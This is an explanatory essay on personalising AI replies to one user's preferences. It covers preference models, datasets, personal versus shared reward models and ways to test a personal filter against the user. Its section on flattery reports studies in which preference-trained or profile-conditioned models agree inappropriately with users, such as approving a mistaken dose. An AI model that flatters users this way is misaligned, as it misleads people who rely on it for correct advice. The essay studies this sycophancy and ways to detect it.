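Suppose reply A scores 4 for "warm" and 1 for "brief", and reply B scores 1 for "warm" and 3 for "brief".

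| | Weight on "warm" | Weight on "brief" | Score of A | Score of B | Chance of choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joan | −0.3 | 0.4 | −0.8 | 0.9 | 15% |
| Her brother | 0.7 | 0.2 | 3.0 | 1.3 | 85% |
| Average of their weights | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 50% |

Both have fairly clear preferences, but a shared model with their average weights can only toss a coin.

### What choices leave open

If Joan picks B, we still don't know why. In this comparison A is 3 points warmer and 2 points less brief, so any weights with the same value of 3w₁ − 2w₂ predict the same choice. Here are three sets that do, along with their predictions for a new pair in which one reply is 3 points warmer and both are equally brief:

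| Weight on "warm" | Weight on "brief" | Chance of choosing B over A | Chance of choosing the warmer reply in the new pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 0.4 | 85% | 29% |
| 0 | 0.85 | 85% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 85% | 82% |

The first set belongs to someone who dislikes warmth, the second to someone who doesn't care about it, and the third to someone who likes warmth but likes brevity more. A hundred more pairs like A and B wouldn't distinguish these three people, but one well-chosen pair would at least begin to.

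This problem is much bigger in real systems. In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) described each option with 4,096 numbers from a language model and asked each participant for only 20 choices. To narrow down the possible explanations, they had a language model list reasons for choosing each option and condense them into ten named dimensions with two ends, such as "Public" against "Private". These look like Kelly's constructs, except that the system supplied them rather than the participants.

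In tests of the dimensions, 450 people judged moral dilemmas and 449 chose films. Models restricted to the named dimensions predicted new choices better than models restricted to ten random directions, by 8.1 percentage points for the dilemmas and 6.8 for the films. Random directions are a weak comparison, but the named dimensions also predicted choices at least as well as the ten directions along which the options varied most.

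#### Concepts that are missing

A model can't learn a concept that isn't among its features, however many choices it is trained on. Suppose a model predicts Joan's choices using only the warmth and brevity of each reply. If two replies match on both, but one tells her to keep her insulin in the fridge, the model will give each a 50% chance of being chosen whatever its weights, even if she rejects the fridge reply every time. If replies with such reminders also tend to be longer, the model may wrongly learn that she prefers short replies, and an AI steered by it may start leaving out the reasons she wants to read.

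A person's choices also can't reveal a value that none of the replies express. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and found wide differences in the values they preferred in a reply. When 21 language models answered the same questions in English, their replies matched only 41% of those preferences. For the average model, a set of four replies included one with traditional values 15% of the time.

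Asking a model to write four replies "that represent diverse values" raised that figure to 60%. Models fine-tuned on these varied sets beat the original model in about 70% to 90% of comparisons, while those fine-tuned on ordinary sets hardly moved towards the target values. A language model made the choices in this test, so the results show what a consistent chooser could teach a model, which may be more than a real person could.

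### Datasets that record who chose what

To study personal weights, researchers need to know which choices came from the same person. Many early datasets don't record this. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) does, and links each person's ratings to a survey about what they want from AI. Participants wrote their own questions and rated replies from up to four models. Zhang and colleagues then built Community Alignment, which has more data per person and uses the varied sets of replies. They compare the two with HH-RLHF, an earlier dataset from Anthropic:

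| | HH-RLHF | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| People | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Choices linked to individuals | No | Yes | Yes |
| Median conversations per person | Unknown | 6 | 26 |
| Median comparisons per person | Unknown | 19 | 67 |
| Comparisons not in English | 0% | 1% | 66% |

Other datasets cover fiction. *Rushes* (Xu, Leandro and colleagues) reports 44,226 choices by 8,167 players of interactive stories, or about five each. *LiteraryTaste* (Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2025) covers fewer people but has more choices from each, with 60 readers who each compared 100 pairs of short passages.

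### Personal models against one shared model

Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran the best direct test with real users in *PRISM-X*. They invited 530 PRISM participants back after two years to chat with four models without knowing which was which. The first was an ordinary Llama model. The second was the same model, further trained on everyone's PRISM ratings. The third also learned a short numerical code for each participant. The fourth received a written description of the participant in its prompt.

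People chose the personal model's first reply 31.8% of the time, the pooled model's 28.5%, the ordinary model's 22.0% and the prompted model's 17.7%. After full conversations, they rated the personal model 5.8 points above the ordinary one on a 100-point scale, and the pooled model 4.3 points above it. About three quarters of the benefit came from training on everyone's ratings, and a quarter from the personal code.

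The poor result for written profiles may not apply to current assistants. The prompted models were small, and most of their penalty came from giving shorter replies than the others.

*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) reanalysed the original PRISM ratings and got a similar result. A simple shared model ranked 65.8% of reply pairs correctly. Adding the most useful kind of personal information raised this by 0.13 points, while using a better shared model raised it by 1.11. Weights learned from a person's other conversations added nothing.

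People still differed in what they wanted. Longer replies generally got higher ratings, but the weight people gave to length varied widely, with a standard deviation of 0.17 around an average of 0.23. If the weights follow a bell curve, about 9% of people prefer shorter replies when everything else is equal, but six conversations weren't enough to identify them.

We can estimate how many would be. When Chen and colleagues simulated people with differences of this size, length weights from two halves of a person's conversations (about three in each half) correlated at only 0.044. If r is the reliability of an estimate, m times as much data should give a reliability of

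mr / (1 + (m − 1)r)

Reaching 0.5 takes about 22 times as much data, or 66 conversations, and reaching 0.8 takes about 260. Joan asks about her medication most weeks, so even the lower target would take her more than a year. Showing her pairs of replies that differ mainly in length would take less time.

#### A result that looks better than it is

*LiteraryTaste* seems much more encouraging. Personal models trained on 90 of a reader's choices predicted the rest with 75.8% accuracy, compared with 67.7% for a model of the majority's taste. Training on 15 choices was enough for about 70%.

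However, the majority model had a different task, which was to predict the verdict of three readers. The personal models also had an unfair advantage. Chung and colleagues tested each one after each of ten rounds of training, on at most ten pairs, and kept the best score. Somebody who guessed at random ten times on ten pairs would get about 74% on their best attempt. Successive rounds of training aren't independent guesses, so the real inflation must be smaller, but a simpler personal model without this advantage reached only about 62%. The majority model's tests had around 200 pairs, so picking the best round would have raised its score much less.

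#### Borrowing from other people

Because each person provides little data, many current methods start from what other people prefer. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026), on image generation, splits each user's weights into a shared part and a personal deviation, and penalizes large deviations. A user who has made no choices gets the shared weights, and each new choice can move that user's weights further from them. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) trains a common set of starting weights that can be adapted with a few examples. *P-GenRM* (2026) groups similar preferences, which helps with new users who have given little feedback.

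Clustering works only if people really fall into groups. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) fitted separate weights for each reader of stories and found two clusters, one mostly of general readers and the other mostly of critics and experts. But these readers came from different datasets, so differences in the stories they read may explain part of the split.

Researchers often test these methods on invented users, so it is hard to tell which would suit Joan. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026), for example, uses three common benchmarks that either construct preferences from standard qualities or simulate users by combining existing reward models. Such users can be very easy to predict. In *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* (2026), a single shared model was right about five simulated users 92.4% of the time before any adaptation, partly because the test compared each user's highest-ranked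 reply with the lowest-ranked one.

Models score lower on harder tests. No model in *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) scored above 76% in any subject area. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026), scores from small reward models trained to judge personalized replies had a correlation of only about 0.3 with human ratings. Trained annotators agreed only moderately with one another, so some of that shortfall comes from disagreement between people.

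### Stated concepts against inferred preferences

Before PRISM participants saw any replies, they rated how much they cared about qualities such as factuality, safety and helpfulness. Chen and colleagues checked whether these priorities matched the ratings people later gave. They found no clear match when they measured each quality by text features, such as the number of cautious phrases for "safety". But people who cared more about a quality did give higher ratings to models that other participants considered strong on it. The stated priorities were therefore informative, but the text features were poor measures of what people had in mind.

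Specific requests were more informative. People who had asked for shorter replies in earlier conversations later gave less weight to length, and those who had asked for longer replies gave it more. Their relative priorities among the seven qualities didn't predict the weight they gave to length. For Joan, "stop explaining what insulin is" would probably help a model more than a rating of 90 out of 100 for "respect".

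In *LiteraryTaste*, combining readers' survey answers with their choices did no better than modelling each reader's choices alone. But an approach that estimated each reader's weights from the survey predicted new readers' choices with 63% accuracy, without having seen any of those choices. This approach also used weights shared by all readers, so we can't tell how much the survey contributed.

Inferring values from ordinary chat is also hard because people don't mention everything they care about. In *AI and My Values*, values inferred from conversations correlated at about 0.58 with participants' own survey answers. In a blind comparison of the two sets of results, 75% of participants said the survey represented them better. One man rated national security 5 out of 6, but the model gave it a 2 because he hadn't mentioned it.

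### The flattery objection

A model that learns from people's choices learns what they like in the moment. Joan won't teach her model to praise her, but she may still teach it to agree with her. Suppose she plans to raise the dose of her medication and chooses a reply that approves over one that tells her to check with her doctor first. The model will then give more weight to agreeing with her, even when she has the dose wrong.

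Kirk and colleagues found signs of this. On 10-point scales, the two models trained on PRISM ratings scored 0.5 points higher for sycophancy (excessive agreement and flattery) and 0.6 points higher for behaving like a friend than models without that training. Participants rewarded both traits. Each extra point of sycophancy went with a rating 2.25 points higher, after allowing for length and other traits. Multiplying 2.25 by the 0.5-point increase suggests that the added sycophancy accounts for only about one of the four to six points by which people preferred these models. The increase also came from training on choices in general, since one of the two models was not personalized.

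People tend to choose the reply that agrees with them, but the strength of this tendency varies between datasets. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) compared how far the preferred and rejected replies in three datasets endorsed what the user had said. The preferred reply was more often the more agreeable one, by a margin of 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena (a site where people vote on replies) and 1.5 in Community Alignment. Much of this agreement was harmless because the user was right. When the user made a mistaken moral or interpersonal claim, the margin was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment. How much flattery a model learns may therefore depend on who makes the choices and how the researchers ask.

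Written profiles carry the same risk. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models a paragraph about an invented user, followed by a message from that user that invited agreement. The profile increased inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 points, with increases ranging from 0.3 for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of someone else had little effect. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) also found more agreement when models had a memory profile of the user, but not in GPT 5.1.

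The effects of personalization also depend on the assistant's role. In *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, Kelley and Riedl (2026) tested nine models and found that personalization generally made them more emotionally validating. When the models' role was to give advice, it also made them more likely to challenge the user's assumptions. That is encouraging for Joan's questions about doses, although she may not like the extra validation.

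### Whether personal models narrow what people see

Personalization could plausibly narrow the perspectives people encounter, but there is little evidence that it does. Kirk and colleagues warn that training on short-term preferences could have this effect, but they didn't measure it. *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025) raises the possibility of an "echo chamber" around each user, and notes that researchers know much more about whether personalization makes models persuasive than about whether it makes them change their positions to suit the user.

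Under the Bradley–Terry model, an assistant could keep an outdated estimate of a user's values. If it decides that Joan dislikes warmth and only offers her cool replies, there will be almost no difference in warmth between any two of them. Her choices can then no longer reveal that she has changed her mind, and the old weight on warmth will stay in place. Including an unusual reply now and then would prevent this, though it would sometimes annoy her.

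A shared model isn't neutral either. The 21 models in Zhang and colleagues' study already expressed a narrow range of views before any personalization, and someone with traditional values might see a wider range with a personal model than without one.

### Letting people correct the weights

One answer to both worries is to describe the learned preferences in words and let the user change them. If Joan could see that her model gave a high weight to "agrees with my plans", she could set that weight to zero. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) presents part of what this would need, a reward model whose score for a reply can be traced to a small number of readable features.

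Wojtowicz and colleagues tested such corrections with real users. After each choice, some participants saw what the model had inferred about them, for example that they "love" emotional depth in films. One group could keep or remove each inference, and another could change its level. Compared with using the choices alone, accuracy on new choices changed as follows:

| | Keep or remove | Change the level |
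|---|---|---|
| Moral dilemmas | +4.5 points | +2.3 points |
| Films | −0.7 points (not significant) | +2.6 points |

The corrections helped most when the model had seen few choices. But in the film study, people who could only keep or remove inferences still preferred the resulting summary of their tastes, even though it didn't predict their choices any better. Joan might also approve a profile because it sounds like her, so her approval isn't enough to show that it works.

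People seem to want this kind of involvement. Kirk and colleagues' participants rated the acceptability of methods that ask for their preferences or judgements at 74 out of 100, compared with 53 for methods that infer preferences from data such as chat history or demographics.

Editing won't remove flattery if the user likes it, and a concept can encourage flattery even when its name sounds harmless. Bhattacharjee and colleagues chose 20 values that seemed likely to reward agreement and had Claude Opus write scoring rules for each. The rules for "social harmony" rewarded replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". They then trained a small model with each set of rules, and another with rules for the opposite value. In all 20 cases, the model trained to express the value agreed inappropriately more often, by 3 points on average and by 6 for "supportiveness".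 With 20 values picked at random, the effect went in both directions. Joan might well tick "supportive" on a list without expecting it to stop the assistant from correcting her. Because the rules are written in plain language, she could delete the line responsible if the system lets her read them.

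## Checking that the model follows the user's meaning

Joan could agree with every line of her filter's definition and still find that the filter hides the wrong posts. Her general impression of the filter is weak evidence too. Of the 20 people who chatted with a bot for *AI and My Values*, 13 finished the study convinced that AI can understand human values, yet most of them preferred a survey's account of their values to the AI's. A proper test compares the filter's decisions with Joan's on posts that were not used to build it.

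### A test for one user

1. Joan expresses her concept through two methods, such as a grid and, some days later, a card sort with different replies. The developer starts from the distinctions that appear in both and treats the others as provisional.
2. She marks 200 posts "hide", "show" or "could go either way". Half come at random from her feed and half are borderline. The developer doesn't see her answers.
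3. The developer builds the filter from other examples and settles on a final version before running it on the 200 posts.
4. A week or two later, Joan judges half of the posts again, shuffled and mixed with new ones.
5. Somebody compares the filter's errors with the changes in her own verdicts.

The two methods in step 1 aren't fully independent. In their study of Agile Deliberation, Wang and colleagues never had anyone define the same concept twice, because the first session would have given people a clear boundary and biased the second. Joan may likewise reuse distinctions from her grid when she sorts the cards, so a distinction that appears in both has less support than it seems to. The filter should also stay off until she has finished step 4, because its output could influence her choices.

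The borderline posts should include ones Joan hesitated over, ones her brother judges differently, and pairs that differ in one detail, such as a reminder about the fridge. Choosing only posts the filter is unsure about could miss those it gets wrong with confidence. The random and borderline halves of the test need separate scores, because the random half estimates how often the filter will be right in her feed, while the borderline half shows whether it agrees with her on close cases.

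A few obvious cases can reveal careless answers. In each session, Boerstler and colleagues included two pairs of patients in which one patient would lose years of life from the transplant, and they discarded the session if the participant failed the check. Joan's obvious case could be a notice about forum maintenance, which nobody would call condescending.

A steered or instructed assistant needs a different test because it writes a new reply each time. It could answer 40 of Joan's questions twice, once with her instruction and once without, and Joan would pick one reply from each pair without knowing which was which. If she picked the instructed reply 28 times and the other 12 times, the test for lopsided label changes would give (28 − 12)² / 40 = 6.4, well above the 3.84 threshold.

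She should also judge each quality separately. *Less Is Personal* (2026) asks human judges about faithfulness to the task, consistency with the user's style and overall preference in three separate questions, so that they don't mistake a correct answer for a personal one. A pharmacist should check the doses, since steering can make a model worse at arithmetic.

### Comparing the filter with Joan herself

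Suppose Joan gives a definite verdict on 100 posts in both sessions, and her two verdicts agree on 85 of them. On the other 15, the filter will always match one verdict and miss the other. If it gets 79 of the 85 right, it matches 86.5% of her verdicts across both sessions (79 plus half of 15). No filter could do better than 92.5% on these posts, which is close to the upper limit from the ceiling formula.

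The filter therefore disagrees with Joan 13.5% of the time, and she disagrees with herself 15% of the time. The filter can still improve, because on six posts she gave the same verdict twice and the filter got it wrong. If all six contain basic reminders, the definition is probably missing something. If most of her 15 changes went from "hide" to "show", she has probably become more lenient, and the filter needs newer labels.

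Some researchers divide a model's accuracy by the person's own consistency. According to *Identity from the Outside* (2026), an 85% score for simulations of survey participants was such a ratio. Since those participants repeated about 80% of their own answers, the simulations must have matched only about 68%. For Joan's filter, the ratio would be 102% (86.5 / 85), which makes the filter look better at predicting her judgments than she is. Reporting accuracy and consistency separately is clearer.

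Joan also has to measure her own consistency, because consistency varies too much between tasks for her to use a figure from another one. When Park and colleagues retested 200 people, the participants repeated only 58% of their answers to personality items and 53% of their choices in economic games, compared with the 80% for the survey.

### How many cases the test needs

In *End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers*, each participant labelled 100 comments to test their own classifiers. With n cases and an accuracy of p, the 95% margin of error is about

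1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

For 90% accuracy on 100 cases, the margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.09 / 100), or about 6 points, so the filter's true accuracy is plausibly between 84% and 96%. Halving the margin takes four times as many cases. Joan's agreement with herself also has a margin, about 7 points for 85% agreement on 100 posts.

The margin of error is much wider for anything rare. If only 10 of 100 random posts are condescending and the filter catches 8, its true recall could be from about 44% to 97%. To measure recall well, Joan needs to collect more posts she would hide.

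Comparing two good filters takes far more cases. Suppose one is 87% accurate and the other 90%, and each judges its own random sample. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level, each filter needs

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.87 × 0.13 + 0.90 × 0.10) / 0.03² ≈ 1,770 cases

That is roughly 1,800 per filter, or about 3,500 in total. At ten seconds each, Joan would spend almost ten hours labelling them.

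She can save a lot of time by running both filters on the same posts. Posts that both get right, or both get wrong, don't help to separate them. Let b be the share of posts that only the better filter gets right, and c the share that only the other gets right. The number of posts needed is then about

7.84 × (b + c) / (b − c)²

If b is 5% and c is 2%, she would need 610 posts, which would take about an hour and forty minutes to label. If the two filters' errors were unrelated, b + c would be about 20% and she would need nearly 1,800 posts, though she could still use the same set for both filters.

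With 100 posts, Joan can detect only large differences. Suppose that on 20 posts exactly one of the two filters is right. A split of 15 to 5 is significant ((15 − 5)² / 20 = 5), but 14 to 6 isn't (3.2). A test this size is good for rejecting a bad filter, but it usually can't show which of two good ones is better.

### The swap test

Joan's filter could score well just by hiding posts that almost everyone finds condescending. One way to check is to run another person's filter on her test posts. If it predicts her verdicts equally well, her own filter has captured nothing personal. Her filter may still be useful, but she could have used the other person's instead of making her own.

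Shaw and Gaines described an early version of this test, the exchange grid. Two people each complete a grid, then fill in each other's without seeing the original ratings. When one geographer filled in another's grid about mapping techniques, the ratings matched closely on only 4 of 12 constructs. One of the worst matches was on the construct "requires no model" versus "requires model", because the two geographers meant different things by "model". The method can also serve as a retest by comparing one person's ratings on two occasions.

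#### Whose model to swap in

A random stranger makes the test too easy to pass. Romanova, Kiselev and colleagues (2026), in *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic*, had a small language model sort news articles into 15 categories with the help of six articles from a user's history. They then replaced the history with other people's:

| History the model received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The user's own | 79.4% |
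| Other people's articles, matched for category and similarity | 78.4% |
| A similar user's | 75.8% |
| A random user's | 69.2% |
| None (a model trained without histories) | 77.1% |

Replacing a user's history with a random user's lowered performance by 10 points, but it also changed the topics covered, so the drop may overstate personalization. When the model saw only the category labels from each history, the gap was still 86% as large. With a carefully matched substitute, the gap with full histories shrank to about one point. For users the model hadn't seen in training, their own history was only 0.65 points better than a similar user's, and the plausible range (−1.1 to 2.2) included zero.

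Other systems pass stricter versions of the test. *PRIME* (2025) replaced each user's profile and individually trained weights with those of other users, ranging from the most similar to the least. Every score fell, even when the replacements came from the most similar user.

Joan can avoid the problem of different topics by having the other person label the same training posts. That person should be another long-term patient, not her brother, whose taste is so different that almost any filter of hers would beat his. Two similar people agree on most posts, so the useful ones are those where they disagree. If they disagree on 30 test posts and Joan's filter matches her label on 22 of them, it has very probably learned something specific to her ((22 − 8)² / 30 = 6.5). If it matches her label on only 16, there is little evidence that it has.

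The filter should also beat one that ignores the user. In *Reproducing Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations* (2026), a recommender that used written profiles scored at most 0.54 at picking out an item the user had chosen, where guessing would score about 0.5. Recommending whatever was popular scored 0.70. The researchers attributed the low score to how the recommender was trained, not to the profiles, but they would have missed the problem without the popularity baseline. For Joan, a good baseline is a filter told only to "hide condescending posts".

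### Language models as judges

Joan can't judge thousands of replies, so a developer may use a language model as the judge. But if the judge is given only the word "condescending", it will probably apply a meaning closer to the dictionary's than to hers. It might rate the polite reply E as acceptable and the blunt reply B as condescending. If the filter is built on a similar model, the filter and the judge may agree almost perfectly while both misread what Joan means by the word.

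Studies that compare model judges with people often don't collect the user's own judgment. *Behaviorally Grounded User Profiles from the Wild for Personalized Alignment* (2026) reports that a model judge agreed with the majority of human annotators on 90% of comparisons between personalized replies. The annotators were nine computer science graduate students who worked from a profile of the user. The result shows that the judge and the majority of annotators usually reach the same judgment from a profile, but not that either would match the user's.

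He, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *PERSONAJUDGE*, tested judges against individuals. Thirty-two trained annotators compared pairs of AI replies for helpfulness, harmlessness or both, and could also answer "neutral". Four language models then tried to predict each person's answers, with up to eight examples of that person's earlier judgements. Some examples included the person's spoken explanation. The average accuracy was:

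| | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 33% | 33% |
| No examples | 45% | 50% |
| Other annotators' examples | 45% | 47% |
| The person's own examples | 48% | 52% |

The last two rows show a swap test, in which the person's own examples did 3 to 4 points better than the swapped-in examples. The researchers' best recommended setup, which uses eight examples and the spoken explanations, reached 58% for harmlessness and 56% for helpfulness. But on average, the personalized judges were not statistically better than always predicting the person's most common answer.

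The models also struggled when someone disagreed with the majority. On those items they gave the person's answer 36% to 37% of the time, barely more than the 33% expected from guessing. People who often departed from the consensus were harder to predict overall. That is a problem for Joan, who wants her own filter because she disagrees with other people. Newer models may do better than the ones in this study, which included Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. He and colleagues also didn't retest the annotators, so some of the errors may reflect the annotators' inconsistency.

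A general description of the user is unlikely to solve this, just as details such as age and gender didn't improve simulated card sorts. In *UXBench Pro*, Hong, Lei and colleagues (2026) give their judge a profile of the user with seven features, including age group, type of device, region, education and how often the person gives negative feedback. They mention a retired person seeking medication advice as someone with distinctive expectations, but the profile doesn't include what such a person finds condescending.

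As with simulated card sorts, a judge's consistency isn't evidence that it follows the user's meaning. When Park and colleagues ran their simulations of the 200 people twice, about 95% of the survey answers were the same both times, which made the simulations more consistent than the people themselves.

A developer can still use a model judge after checking it against Joan. The developer should give the judge her definition and some labelled examples, then have it rate the posts in her test set that she rated the same way twice. If it agrees with her on the borderline posts as well as the easy ones, it can screen larger batches, and she can check a sample. The developer should repeat the check whenever the model used as the judge changes.

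### Studies that come close

No published study seems to have taken a repertory grid, ladder or card sort through to a working language model or classifier, tested it on new cases, and then retested the same person. Several have done part of this:

| Study | How people expressed the concept | What the researchers built | Test | Later sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shaw and Gaines | Repertory grids | Rules for an expert system | Experts rated the rules | Not part of the procedure |
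| Aithal and colleagues | Laddering | An automated interviewer | Scripted answers | No |
| Bohra and colleagues | Questions about ten emails | An email classifier | Ten new emails each | No |
| Wang and colleagues | Definitions and borderline images | An image classifier | 200 new images each | No |
| Keswani and colleagues | Choices between two patients | A model of each person's choices | Choices from other sessions | Yes |

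Shaw and Gaines come closest to using a grid this way. They derive rules from the grids, then have each expert rate a sample of those rules on a four-point scale from correct to incorrect. But a rule can sound right and still give the wrong answer in new cases. Kuric and colleagues had language models sort cards, which is a different task from teaching a model to sort them as a particular person would.

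Keswani and colleagues come closest to the retesting described here, but they inferred each person's priorities from choices and did not ask people to express a concept in their own words. A study that combined their repeated sessions with Agile Deliberation's definitions and held-out images would cover most of the test.

The time required may be one reason nobody has done so. The Agile Deliberation study took about 27 hours for nine people and did not include a retest. A study with 30 people and 100 repeated posts each could show whether a method works on average, but each person's accuracy would have a margin of error of about 6 points. Joan would still need to test her own filter.
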